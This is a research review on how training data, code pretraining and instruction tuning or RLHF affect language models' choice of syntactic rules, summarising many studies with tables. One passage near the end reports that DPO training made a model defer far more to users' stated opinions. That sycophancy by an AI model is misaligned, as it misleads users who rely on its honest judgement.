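Whole collections of text differ in vocabulary, sentence length and subject matter. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, changed much less of the training text. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine BLiMP patterns with the lowest scores, all below 50%. For each pattern, they trained a new model with 1% of the web text replaced by documents that another language model had written to include that pattern, with only about 3,000 sentences of it in total. They also trained a control model with the same amount of synthetic text that targeted no pattern.

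The table shows five of the nine patterns, with invented sentence pairs to illustrate them.

| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Web text only | 1% untargeted text | 1% targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the doctors who Karla respects ever sleep. | The doctors who only Karla respects ever sleep. | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| It's herself that Karen criticised. | It's herself that criticised Karen. | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
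| Should the guard ever smile? | The guard should ever smile. | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| Nina knows who the man that saw Mary hugged. | Nina knows that the man that saw Mary hugged. | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
| The actresses who admired Alice hurt themselves. | The actresses who admired Alice hurt herself. | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

Targeted text improved accuracy on eight of the nine patterns by 12 to 49 percentage points, although two of the eight stayed below 50%. The overall BLiMP score generally stayed the same or rose slightly. For the pattern in the second row, about 30 examples raised accuracy from 37% to 72%. Accuracy on other patterns changed less regularly with the amount of targeted text. For the pattern in the first row, it was 42% with 0.01% targeted text, 31% with 0.1%, and 69% with 1%.

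The pattern in the last row, which did not improve, is most like the syntax tests in this report. A relative clause separates the subject from "themselves", and agreeing with the nearest noun, "Alice", gives the wrong answer, as agree-recent does in tense reinflection. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the model needs many more examples to overcome the nearby noun's influence. In Qin and colleagues' artificial language, by contrast, sentences with a clause in the subject made up at least half of the training sets that most strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

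Learning a pattern from examples of it is also different from applying a rule to a pattern missing from the examples. Renduchintala and Bhatia's synthetic text followed the same templates as the test patterns, so the improvements show that a small model can learn most of these patterns when its training text contains them. They are weaker evidence about which rule a model would learn from ambiguous examples.

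### Evidence from another language

Large models train on many languages, so evidence for structure in one language might influence how a model handles another. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this with subject-verb agreement in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* They first trained GPT-2 models on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia in English, German, Russian or Japanese. In one version of the text, half of the sentences supported the hierarchical rule, either because a noun came between the subject and the verb or because the clauses were deeply nested. The other version contained no such sentences. The researchers then trained all the models on English text without this evidence and tested them on English minimal pairs.

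The table shows how many percentage points the evidence in the first language added to accuracy on the English part of CLAMS. For the last two columns, the researchers gave most or all of the English tokens new identities, so that a word in the second stage no longer matched the same word in the first.

| First language | Full shared vocabulary | 1,000 shared tokens | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
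| English | +5.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| German | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Russian | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The largest gain in the full-overlap column is modest, from 56% to 61.5% accuracy. When the two stages shared no tokens, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero, even when both languages were English and had the same grammar. Sharing a thousand tokens restored the effect for English. The models had apparently learned a preference for structure that was tied to particular words. On a smaller set of naturally occurring sentences, only English as the first language gave a reliable gain.

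This design may make transfer look weaker than it is in practice, because Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the transformer's layers during the second stage, so the model could adapt only its representations of words. A multilingual model learns its languages together and adjusts all its weights. For example, mT5, which was pretrained on large amounts of English and German, moved the correct object in German passives after Mueller and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned it on passives only in English.

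### A larger vocabulary

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied vocabulary in a task whose only grammar is a pattern of repetition. A prompt might show "yak newt newt" and then "quail walrus", and the model has to repeat the second word, "walrus". If the example were "yak newt yak", the answer would be "quail". They trained models with the same design as GPT-2 small from scratch on up to 5 million prompts, using arbitrary symbols rather than real words as tokens.

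They made some training sets ambiguous in much the same way as the syntax tests. Half of the tokens appeared only in the first role and half only in the second, so a model could succeed by memorising each token's role without learning the pattern. At test time, the tokens swapped roles. Models trained on these sets with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well on ordinary test prompts but failed after the swap. Models trained with larger vocabularies still did well after the swap, presumably because memorising every token's role becomes harder as the vocabulary grows, while the pattern stays the same.

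Li and Webb also looked for an internal representation of the pattern. In a model trained without fixed roles, they changed the activity at one position from its average for one pattern to its average for the other. The answer changed accordingly in 0% of cases with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and nearly 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the figure for 100 tokens to 95%. A network with no attention layers showed the same dependence on vocabulary, which suggests that the data mattered more than the network's design.

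This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that varied sentence shapes discourage memorising. It seems to conflict with Mueller and Linzen's suggestion that a small vocabulary helps, but the tasks differ. A model of English has to learn that "yak" is a noun before it can apply a rule about nouns, and repetition makes that easier, whereas Li and Webb's tokens had no grammatical categories to learn.

### How far the results carry over to large models

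All of these training experiments used small models. Mueller and Linzen's largest had 268 million parameters and none of the others had much more than 100 million, whereas Llama 2 has 70 billion. Qin and colleagues, who trained their models on a language with a 72-word vocabulary, warn that their findings may not hold at larger scale or when a model learns many tasks at once.

Some of these effects probably cannot explain differences between large models. A large model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the 500 that were enough in Li and Webb's task, and its web training text contains many more than 50 sentence shapes. The ten models in the 2023 prompt experiments would all have passed both thresholds. Small amounts of speech to children are also unlikely to matter among hundreds of billions of tokens, since adding them to 100 million words did not help.

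Gaps in coverage are more likely to persist, because more text of the same kind does not always fill them. When Renduchintala and Bhatia trained GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens of web text instead of 100 million, its accuracy on the "herself that Karen criticised" pattern stayed at about 36%. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and over 15 trillion training tokens, scored 49.6%, while the small model reached 78.9% with targeted text. Two large models might therefore differ on a particular construction because one had more examples of it. Renduchintala and Bhatia did not test whether targeted text would help a model with billions of parameters.

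Evidence from finished large models is less direct. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek, for the plurals of invented words in four languages. The models were more accurate in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek, which matched the number of speakers better than the complexity of the grammar. The researchers assumed that languages with more speakers have more training text, because developers do not publish the amounts. The test also concerned word endings rather than sentence structure.

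A direct test would be to train several large models on texts that differ only in their share of centre-embedded sentences, then give each model the ambiguous prompts. Outsiders cannot measure that share for most existing models. Developers have sometimes published a rougher figure, the proportion of the training text that is source code. It ranged from 4% to 20% among the models in the 2023 study for which estimates exist.

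## Does pretraining on code help?

Pretraining on code helps on some tests of generalisation and hurts on others. The evidence that it helps a model apply syntactic rules comes from comparing finished models, which differ in much more than code. Researchers who trained models that differed only in the share of code in their training data got mixed results, including clearly worse performance on one of the three syntactic transformations.

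### The comparison of finished models

Mueller and colleagues found that models pretrained on more code scored higher on average with each type of prompt. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, whose pretraining data was an estimated 20% code, outperformed every other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 model. CodeLlama, also trained on about 20% code, significantly outperformed Llama 2, trained on about 4%, on question formation, but the two performed about equally well on tense reinflection.

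The OpenAI comparison is weaker evidence that pretraining on code helps than it looks. Text-davinci-002 is a fine-tuned version of code-davinci-002, so code cannot explain why one beat the other. Code could explain the gap between code-davinci-002 and GPT-3, but GPT-3 also had about 100 billion fewer training tokens, had been fine-tuned, and did poorly even on the ID test. Nor does code explain why Llama 2 generalised better than PaLM, which had about the same share of code in its training data.

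CodeLlama and Llama 2 make a better comparison, because Meta built CodeLlama from Llama 2. But the only difference between the tested versions that favours Llama 2 is its larger number of parameters. CodeLlama's instruction tuning, its selection as the best version in preliminary trials and Llama 2's reduced precision could all have given CodeLlama an advantage unrelated to code. CodeLlama's extra 500 billion training tokens might also have helped even if they had been ordinary English.

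The tie on tense reinflection is also evidence against a broad effect, because a general preference for structure should appear on both tasks. On HANS, which tests for inference shortcuts, Mueller and colleagues found that models pretrained on code did not do consistently better or worse.

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) looked for an effect of code across a larger group of 35 finished models. They gave the models seven experiments from cognitive psychology, such as choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown rewards, and the models had to learn from the prompt alone. They then used a regression to predict performance from each model's features, grouping fine-tuned versions of the same model together. The number of parameters had a significant effect (p < 0.001), while training on code and the size of the training set had no substantial effect.

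This is nearly the reverse of what Mueller and colleagues reported, but none of the seven experiments tests syntax. The null result is evidence against a general benefit of pretraining on code for learning from a prompt, but it does not rule out a narrower one.

### Changing only the share of code

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained their own models on mixtures of English web text and code from public GitHub repositories. If m is the share of code, the numbers of tokens of code and language are

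N_code = m × N_total and N_lang = (1 − m) × N_total

They used two designs. In the competitive design, N_total stayed at 132 billion tokens while m went from 0 to 90%, so every token of code replaced a token of English. In the additive design, N_lang stayed at 132 billion and code came on top, which gives

N_total = N_lang / (1 − m)

When m was at its maximum of 50%, a model therefore trained on 264 billion tokens. The researchers also trained models on the same total numbers of tokens, but only in English, to separate the effect of code from that of longer training.

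Every model had about 374 million parameters. The researchers trained five models with different random seeds on each mixture, which takes more compute than most studies of pretraining have. They then fine-tuned the models on English passives, on COGS, where the task is to translate sentences into logical forms, and on COGS-vf, which has a simpler notation. In COGS-vf, "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))`. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

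Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code. A slope of 0.147 means predicted accuracy rises by 14.7 percentage points as the share goes from 0 to 100%. The table gives the slopes for sentences with new structures in COGS-vf and for passives, and the accuracy each line predicts at two shares of code. In the rows for added English, the 50% column refers to a model trained on 264 billion tokens of English and no code.

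| OOD test | Change to the training text | Slope | Accuracy at 0% | Accuracy at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS-vf, new structures | Code replaces English | 0.147 | 19% | 26% |
| COGS-vf, new structures | Code added | 0.165 | 16% | 24% |
| COGS-vf, new structures | English added instead | −0.048 | 17% | 15% |
| English passives | Code replaces English | −0.416 | 89% | 69% |
| English passives | Code added | −0.263 | 78% | 64% |
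| English passives | English added instead | −0.193 | 91% | 82% |

Pretraining on code helped with new structures in COGS-vf even when the code replaced English, while extra English did not help. On the original COGS, accuracy on new structures stayed near zero with or without code. Accuracy on known words in new positions was already at least 93% on both versions, so code could add only a point or two.

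On passives, by contrast, accuracy fell when code was added. Part of the loss in the additive design was unrelated to code, because accuracy also fell when the researchers added only English. But models with added code still did worse than models with the same amount of added English, by about 17 points at the 50% mark.

The lines are only rough summaries. All three designs use the same model at 0% code, so their lines for passives should start at the same height, but they start at points from 78% to 91%. Accuracy may have dropped sharply with the first additions of code and more slowly after that.

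The slopes also cover a much wider range of code percentages than the gap between real models. For an increase from 4% to 20% code, roughly the difference between Llama 2 and CodeLlama, the competitive lines predict a gain of about 2 points on COGS-vf and a loss of about 7 points on passives. Effects of that size would be hard to detect with 100 test sentences per task, the number used in the prompt experiments.

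### What the bracket check rules out

Code might have helped on COGS-vf only because programs and logical forms both need balanced brackets, so a model trained on more code might make fewer mistakes in the notation. Petty and colleagues tested this by counting how many outputs had balanced brackets, whether or not the content was correct.

Pretraining on code made little difference to how many outputs had balanced brackets. For new structures in COGS-vf, about 65% of outputs were balanced without code. The slope of that share against the amount of code was −0.033 in the competitive design, where code replaced English, and 0.049 in the additive design, where code was added to the English. Even if every additional balanced output had also been correct, this would account for less than a third of the gain in accuracy in the additive design and none of it in the competitive one. On the original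 COGS, about 98% of outputs for new structures were balanced but only about 1% were correct, so unbalanced brackets can explain few of the errors.

Petty and colleagues conclude that code helped the models work out which noun plays which role, such as the eater or the thing eaten. The check is crude, though, because an output can have balanced brackets and still break the notation in other ways. A COGS-vf answer also looks much like a function call with named arguments, which is common in Python, so familiarity with that format could still explain some of the gain. That would fit the finding that code helped much less on the original COGS, whose notation looks more like logic than a program.

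### Effects on other tasks

Petty and colleagues found that code generally helped on multiple-choice arithmetic questions from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and helped more as the numbers got longer. When code replaced English, accuracy peaked at 40 to 50% code. Accuracy fell on tasks about word parts, implied meanings and general knowledge.

Across all the multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, they compared the slopes with those they got after shuffling the shares of code. Code significantly increased the spread of the slopes (p = 0.0002) and raised the upper quartile (p = 0.006) but did not significantly change the average, so it made the models better at some tasks and worse at others.

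Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, ran a larger set of experiments, with 64 pretraining runs at 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters. In one series they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0 to 100% of the data. Average performance on 11 natural-language reasoning benchmarks peaked at 25% code, where it was 3.4% higher than with none. This is a relative gain, so a model that scored 50% without code would score about 52% with it. Performance stayed fairly steady up to 75% code, then fell sharply. Performance on world-knowledge tasks declined from the start, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

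The order of training mattered more than the share of code. A model that trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens of mostly English did 8.8% better on the reasoning benchmarks than a model that trained only on English. A model that trained on equal parts of both throughout gained 3.2%. CodeLlama trained on code after ordinary text, so these results are weak evidence about it. The benchmarks include inference and sentence completion, but none of them tests which syntactic rule a model prefers.

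Later results are also uneven. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) found that further training on a balanced mixture of code examples after pretraining improved average question-answering performance in all six models tested, although performance on some individual tasks got worse.

### Why code might help with sentence structure

Mueller and colleagues suggest that nested structure, tracking over long distances and grounding could each explain the effect of pretraining on code, but they did not test any of these explanations.

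Nesting is common in programs. A function call can contain another function call, and a closing bracket must match the right opening one however much comes between them. Learning this may help a model connect a subject to its verb across a relative clause.

Experiments with artificial languages come closest to testing the idea, because strings of brackets have structure but no words or meaning. As *What Survives the Reset* (2026) notes, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky showed in 2020 that LSTMs predicted natural language better after training on code, brackets or music.

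In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) similarly trained transformers of 160 million parameters, first briefly on one of four artificial languages and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. Three of the languages consisted of brackets, and the fourth of strings that repeat themselves, such as "123123". All four raised accuracy on BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs, while a similar warm-up on ordinary text did not. Starting with random strings made the models worse at predicting text. The attention heads that the models developed for the artificial languages remained important for judging grammar later.

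This is good evidence that a model can carry structure over from a language without words. It is weaker evidence that nesting in particular helps, because the repeating strings, which have no nesting, also raised BLiMP accuracy.

The effect on grammar also became less clear in larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* covers models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters and four kinds of training text, some with as much as 12% code. In the main comparison of 12 combinations of model size and training text, training on brackets first usually improved general benchmarks by about a point. But only one of the 12 showed a gain on BLiMP larger than the normal variation during training.

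The models did get better at retrieval, that is, at repeating a list of nouns from much earlier in a text, in all 12 combinations. A warm-up on the successive states of a grid of cells, which involves no nesting, helped on the general benchmarks about as much as a warm-up on brackets. In each warm-up, the model has to find one specific earlier item. Code requires the same skill, for example when a program uses a variable it defined many lines before. If pretraining on code works the same way, it probably improves retrieval more than grammar.

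Researchers also disagree about how useful such warm-ups are. Hu and colleagues found that a short period of training on brackets helped more than the same amount of training on natural language. However, *What Survives the Reset* cites 2026 work by Stern and colleagues in which bracket training did no better when the amount of computation was equal.

Programs also change their variables, so a model has to track the current values to predict what comes next. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested whether this skill carries over to English. Their prompts described the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 changes, such as "Remove the car from Box 0", and the model had to say what each box contained at the end.

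They compared models with versions that the developers had trained further on code. The code versions of DeepSeek and of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models did consistently better on boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were minor for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Gemma. Except on the boxes with the fewest changes, neither version of either model did better than a baseline that guessed from the objects mentioned with each box.

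These pairs are better matched than those in the syntax experiments, because both models in a pair were the same size and neither was instruction-tuned. However, the code versions had trained on 500 billion to 2 trillion extra tokens, and Kim and colleagues had no models trained on the same amount of extra English for comparison. Further training on mathematics, which is also highly structured, gave no consistent gain, but some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code ones.

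Getting better at tracking boxes would not necessarily help a model form questions. To form a question about a newt, the model has to find the main auxiliary in one short sentence, with no changes to track.

Grounding is a connection between symbols and something outside the text. Words in a corpus appear only with other words, but a program does something definite when it runs, and comments often describe in English what the code does. Petty and colleagues suspect that these pairs of comments and code matter, and suggest testing this by removing the comments. There is no direct evidence yet that grounding helps with syntax, and it seems the least likely explanation for improved question formation, since a model can move the right auxiliary without knowing what the nouns mean. Grounding should matter more on HANS, where the model has to judge what follows from a sentence, but code gave no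 consistent advantage there.

Separating these properties would require changing the code itself. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a method for comparing models fine-tuned on the same examples written in English, in code, and in code altered by removing whitespace, shuffling comments or rewriting it as pseudocode. Pretraining models on such variants and then testing them on the question task could show which feature of code matters.

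### How both findings could hold

Petty and colleagues say their results on passives partly conflict with those of Mueller and colleagues. The two experiments differ in so many ways that both sets of results could be right.

One difference between the studies is that Mueller and colleagues put eight examples in a prompt, while Petty and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps. Pretraining on code could make a model better at picking up a pattern from its prompt, which would fit the gains in retrieval. Fine-tuning would make that skill unnecessary. Ghosh and colleagues also found, using artificial languages, that models differ more in how well they learn from a prompt than from fine-tuning. But Llama 2 learned the question task from its prompt well enough to pass the in-distribution test. Pretraining on code also gave no clear advantage on HANS or in Coda-Forno and colleagues'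 experiments, which relied on prompts too.

The kind of output may also matter. In Petty and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on code helped when the answer was a formal expression and hurt when it was an English sentence. This distinction fits their own results but makes the earlier ones harder to explain, because CodeLlama was better at forming questions, which are English sentences. It can reconcile the two studies only if something else, such as prompting or model size, outweighs it.

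Model size is a more promising explanation. The models that Petty and colleagues trained were about a hundredth the size of CodeLlama, and they note that models this small cannot show how code affects more advanced in-context learning. Code may crowd out what a small model learns from English, while a large model has more room for both. CodeLlama had also trained on 2 trillion tokens of mostly natural language before the extra code. Kim and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since code clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters but helped only slightly at 7 billion.

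Aryabumi and colleagues, however, found the same trends at 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters, although both sizes are small by current standards. Some effects of training text do reverse as models grow. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) compared web text filtered for educational content with ordinary web text. The filtered text raised accuracy on natural language inference by 5.0 points in models with 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points in models with 1 billion.

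The two studies also measured different things. Mueller and colleagues checked only the first word of each question, whereas Petty and colleagues required the whole passive sentence to be correct. Code might therefore have made the small models less accurate at producing English without making them more likely to follow the linear rule. Measuring object accuracy, as Mueller and colleagues did for passives in 2022, would show whether this happened.

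There may also be nothing to reconcile, if CodeLlama's lead on questions came from its instruction tuning, its extra tokens or Llama 2's reduced precision. Anyone could check much of this with modest compute. Meta released Llama 2 and CodeLlama at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, including CodeLlama versions without instruction tuning. Running the question task on these pairs at the same precision would leave the extra training on code as the main difference. The same extra training would matter less in a comparison of newer models, because most of them have already seen plenty of code. Llama 3's pretraining text was 17% code, about four times the share in Llama 2's.

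## Do instruction tuning and human feedback help or harm?

Instruction tuning and RLHF make a model better at following requests, but nobody has shown that they make it more likely to pick the hierarchical rule from ambiguous exemplars. In the 2023 prompt experiments, OpenAI's RLHF model generalised worse than closely related models without RLHF. Tuned models also often score below their base models on minimal pairs, though part of that gap comes from how researchers measure it.

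### Why later training could change the rule

A model has already learned most of its English before instruction tuning and human feedback begin. They could still change how it forms questions, because a model that can apply both rules has to use one of them. Instruction tuning trains a model to work out a task from a prompt, which could help it infer the rule from eight examples.

RLHF rewards a model according to what people think of its whole answer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this brings the model's answers closer to people's idea of quality but may reduce the weight it gives to sentence structure. They suspect that fine-tuning on good answers matches people's judgements less closely but better preserves sensitivity to syntax. They did not test either idea.

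Developers have changed their methods since then. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three stages of post-training for the open OLMo 2 models. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which here means instruction tuning. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the better one. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Findings about RLHF may not apply to RLVR, because RLVR does not depend on people's opinions of an answer.

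### The OpenAI and PaLM comparisons

Three GPT-3.5 models come closest to a series that differs only in what training they received after pretraining. Code-davinci-002 received no further training. OpenAI fine-tuned it to make text-davinci-002 and used RLHF for text-davinci-003.

Text-davinci-003 did at least as well as the other GPT-3.5 models on the ID tests, but on the OOD tests it did consistently worse than text-davinci-002 and CodeLlama, which had both learned from demonstrations. Mueller and colleagues conclude that RLHF may harm OOD generalisation. They call the finding preliminary and recommend testing RLHF separately in models of various designs and sizes.

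In the same series, code-davinci-002 generalised better than both of the tuned models, so these results do not show that instruction tuning helps. Taken at face value, the models' ranking suggests that each kind of later training did some harm.

But the models may have differed in other ways. Mueller and colleagues could say only that text-davinci-003's pretraining was similar to text-davinci-002's. Part of the gap may also be due to chance. Text-davinci-002 had learned from human ratings too, since its training examples included highly rated outputs, so the two models differed in how OpenAI used the ratings.

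RLHF does not always ruin generalisation. GPT-4 was one of the two strongest models on the transformations, and OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-4 with RLHF.

PaLM and Flan-PaLM are a better-matched pair, because they are the same size and instruction tuning added very little training text. Mueller and colleagues discuss the two together and mention no gap between them on the transformations, although Flan-PaLM accepted more invalid inferences on HANS. The only hint that instruction tuning helps comes from preliminary trials, in which the tuned version of CodeLlama did best.

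### Base and tuned models on minimal pairs

A base model and its tuned version share their size and pretraining, so comparing them avoids most of these problems. *UrBLiMP* makes this comparison on Urdu minimal pairs for four sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows how often each model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

| Parameters | Base model | Tuned model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
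| 1 billion | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 |
| 4 billion | 88.1% | 78.9% | 9.2 |
| 12 billion | 92.7% | 85.9% | 6.8 |
| 27 billion | 92.4% | 86.8% | 5.6 |

The base models did significantly better than their instruction-tuned versions at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. Accuracy fell more on some grammatical patterns than on others. Urdu speakers say the equivalent of "to me this blog post came liking", and on pairs that test this use of "to me" instead of "I", the 27-billion-parameter model fell from 84% to 56% after tuning. Its accuracy on verb aspect stayed at 100%. IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite model improved from 77% to 92% on the "to me" pairs after tuning, although its average fell slightly.

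The same tendency appears in many languages. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) tests agreement in 101 languages. In its regression across 42 models, post-training lowered average accuracy by about 3.3 points after controlling for size and model family. The losses were smaller in English, where Llama 3 70B went from 99.0% to 98.3% and Gemma 3 27B from 98.6% to 96.0%.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, examined base and tuned models from six families on a version of the same test. A loss of a few points means more when the base model was already close to guessing, so they divided the loss by the base model's margin over chance:

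(base accuracy − tuned accuracy) / (base accuracy − 50%)

The base Gemma 3 27B scored 99.2% on English and lost 3.0 points after tuning, which is 6% of its margin above chance. On Hebrew it scored 92.2% and lost 7.9 points, or 19% of its margin. Averaged over languages, the loss for the largest model in each family ranged from 1.4% for TinyAya (3.35 billion parameters) to 30.9% for Gemma 4 31B. Chen and Jumelet could not tell which part of the training caused the losses, because the developers had not published their methods.

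They also looked at which pairs Gemma 4 31B got right before tuning and wrong after it. Tuning turned 14.5% of all answers from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right. Only 6 of the 43 English pairs that the model lost had a noun of a different number between the subject and the verb, whereas most should have had one if tuning had pushed the model towards agree-recent. The other 37 included "Many details remain to be worked out" against the same sentence with "remains". The tuned model had become less accurate at agreement without showing much sign of a linear rule.

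### When sentence probability stops being a fair measure

Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain sentences but tuned models on the same sentences in chat formatting. A tuned model's probabilities may reflect which text is likely in a conversation more than which sentences are grammatical. Wang and colleagues left tuned models out of their study of grammaticality because tuning changes next-word predictions in this way.

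*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds BLiMP's 67 patterns with common, rare and very rare words, and compares two ways of measuring grammatical knowledge. The first compares the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair. The second asks the model whether each sentence is acceptable and counts a pair as correct if "yes" is more probable for the grammatical one. The table gives average accuracy over the three levels of word frequency.

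| Model | Sentence probability, base | Sentence probability, tuned | Yes/no question, base | Yes/no question, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4% | 58.9% | 81.1% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3% | 76.4% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6% | 75.2% | 85.9% | 87.2% |

Tuning greatly lowered Gemma's score on sentence probabilities, but the tuned model had the highest score of any model on the yes/no question, so it still had the grammatical knowledge. White and Arase write that tuning consistently lowered the probability scores, but Llama's score rose by about a point.

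Hu and Levy found earlier that sentence probabilities are better evidence of what a model knows than its answers to questions about grammar. For large tuned models tested on English, trusting the probabilities over the answers now looks doubtful. The yes/no result is not general, though. When Chen and Jumelet asked models to choose the correct sentence in each of the 101 languages, the tuned models averaged 69.6% and the base models 70.1%.

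Other comparisons are just as mixed. On the Quebec French pairs of *QFrBLiMP* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 70B did better than the tuned version on ten of the 20 patterns, worse on eight, and the same on two. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), base Qwen3 models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while tuned ones were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the answer depended on arithmetic. The researchers attribute this to the training data, since "a" and "an" are more typical of pretraining text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

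### Do tuned models respond less to the prompt?

Minimal pairs test what a model knows about English, whereas the transformation tasks also require it to use the structure of the sentences in its prompt. Eberstadt (2026) studied a simpler form of this in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, measuring how often a model's reply repeats grammatical patterns from the line just before it.

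Eberstadt used 707 English conversations in which other researchers had replaced one speaker's lines with replies from a model. Eberstadt parsed each line into grammar rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and checked which rules from the human's line reappeared in the model's reply. The 16 models were base and tuned versions of eight Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

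In all eight pairs, the tuned model reused more of the rules in the preceding line than the base model did (19 to 26%, against 14 to 17%). But the tuned models' replies also contained more grammatical structure, so they overlapped more with any line, including lines from unrelated conversations.

Eberstadt therefore measured how much more likely models were to reuse a rule from the real preceding line than from an unrelated one. The odds were about 3.2 times as high for base models and 2.4 times as high for tuned ones. Among replies with the same amount of structure, the odds that a tuned model would reuse a given rule were about 40% lower than for a base model. So tuned models depended less on the preceding line.

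A model that responds less to the structure of its prompt might also learn less from exemplars, which would fit the result for text-davinci-003. The connection is loose, however, because the real preceding line shares a topic with the reply, which may explain some of the reuse. Copying also would not solve the question task, since no exemplar question has a relative clause in its subject.

Tuning also leaves some older shortcuts in place. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), OLMo 2 models learned false links between sentence patterns and subject areas, and neither size nor instruction tuning removed these links. Larger tuned models handled reworded prompts better, scoring 53% at 1 billion parameters and 84% at 13 billion, but only within the familiar subject area. Like text-davinci-003, they did well on familiar cases but less well on new ones.

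### One model through each stage

Testing the same model after each training stage shows where its performance changes. Nobody appears to have published such a test with the question task. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports one for a simpler skill, recalling information from the prompt. OLMo 2 7B failed on 194 of 400 items as a base model, 58 after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. Almost all of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, which is evidence that instruction tuning helps a model use information in its prompt.

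Reinforcement learning on programming tasks had the opposite effect on a related model. Over 2,400 training steps, its recall at one level of difficulty fell from 59% to 51%. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity could still find the information about as well as before, so the model seems to have become worse at using information it still represented.

Researchers disagree about how well reinforcement learning generalises. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on one version of the rules of a game or navigation task, then tested it on changed rules. The model handled the new rules much better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can favour a general solution over a narrow one.

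*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for Qwen3 8B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 20.4% of new two-step tasks at least once in 64 attempts. The best reinforcement learning run raised this to 24.4%, an increase the researchers treat as within the range of chance. On three-step tasks, the rate rose from 1.0% to at most 1.8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at combinations it could already solve but did not enable it to solve new ones.

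*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found a similar narrowing in a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. After RLVR, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. If the same happened with syntax, a model that sometimes used each rule might come to use its preferred one nearly all the time. Whether that helped would depend on which rule it preferred beforehand.

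The two kinds of result are compatible, because how much a model gains may depend on how close the training task is to the test. None of these experiments rewarded a model for forming questions, and ordinary RLHF or RLVR would rarely do so either.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

The text-davinci-003 result, the losses on minimal pairs and the weaker response to preceding sentences all suggest harm. Only the text-davinci-003 result involves choosing a rule from exemplars, and it comes from a single model. The evidence for help is better recall from the prompt and better answers to direct questions about English grammar, but neither shows that a model would choose the hierarchical rule. The evidence of harm is more relevant, but it is too limited to support a general claim about RLHF.

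Much of a better test could use existing models. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the developers of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 8B have published a version of each model after every stage of training. The paper uses these versions to study whether models agree too readily with users. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a user's stated opinion rose from 19 to 42 points after DPO, so a single training stage can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

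Researchers could test every version with the same exemplars, the same ID and OOD sentences, the same numerical precision and no randomness in the output. They would need to run each version on both plain text and chat formatting, because a base model has not learned the chat format and a tuned model may do worse without it. Comparing the probabilities of the hierarchical and linear answers, as well as the answers the model writes, would help distinguish a change in the rule a model follows from a change in the style of its answers.

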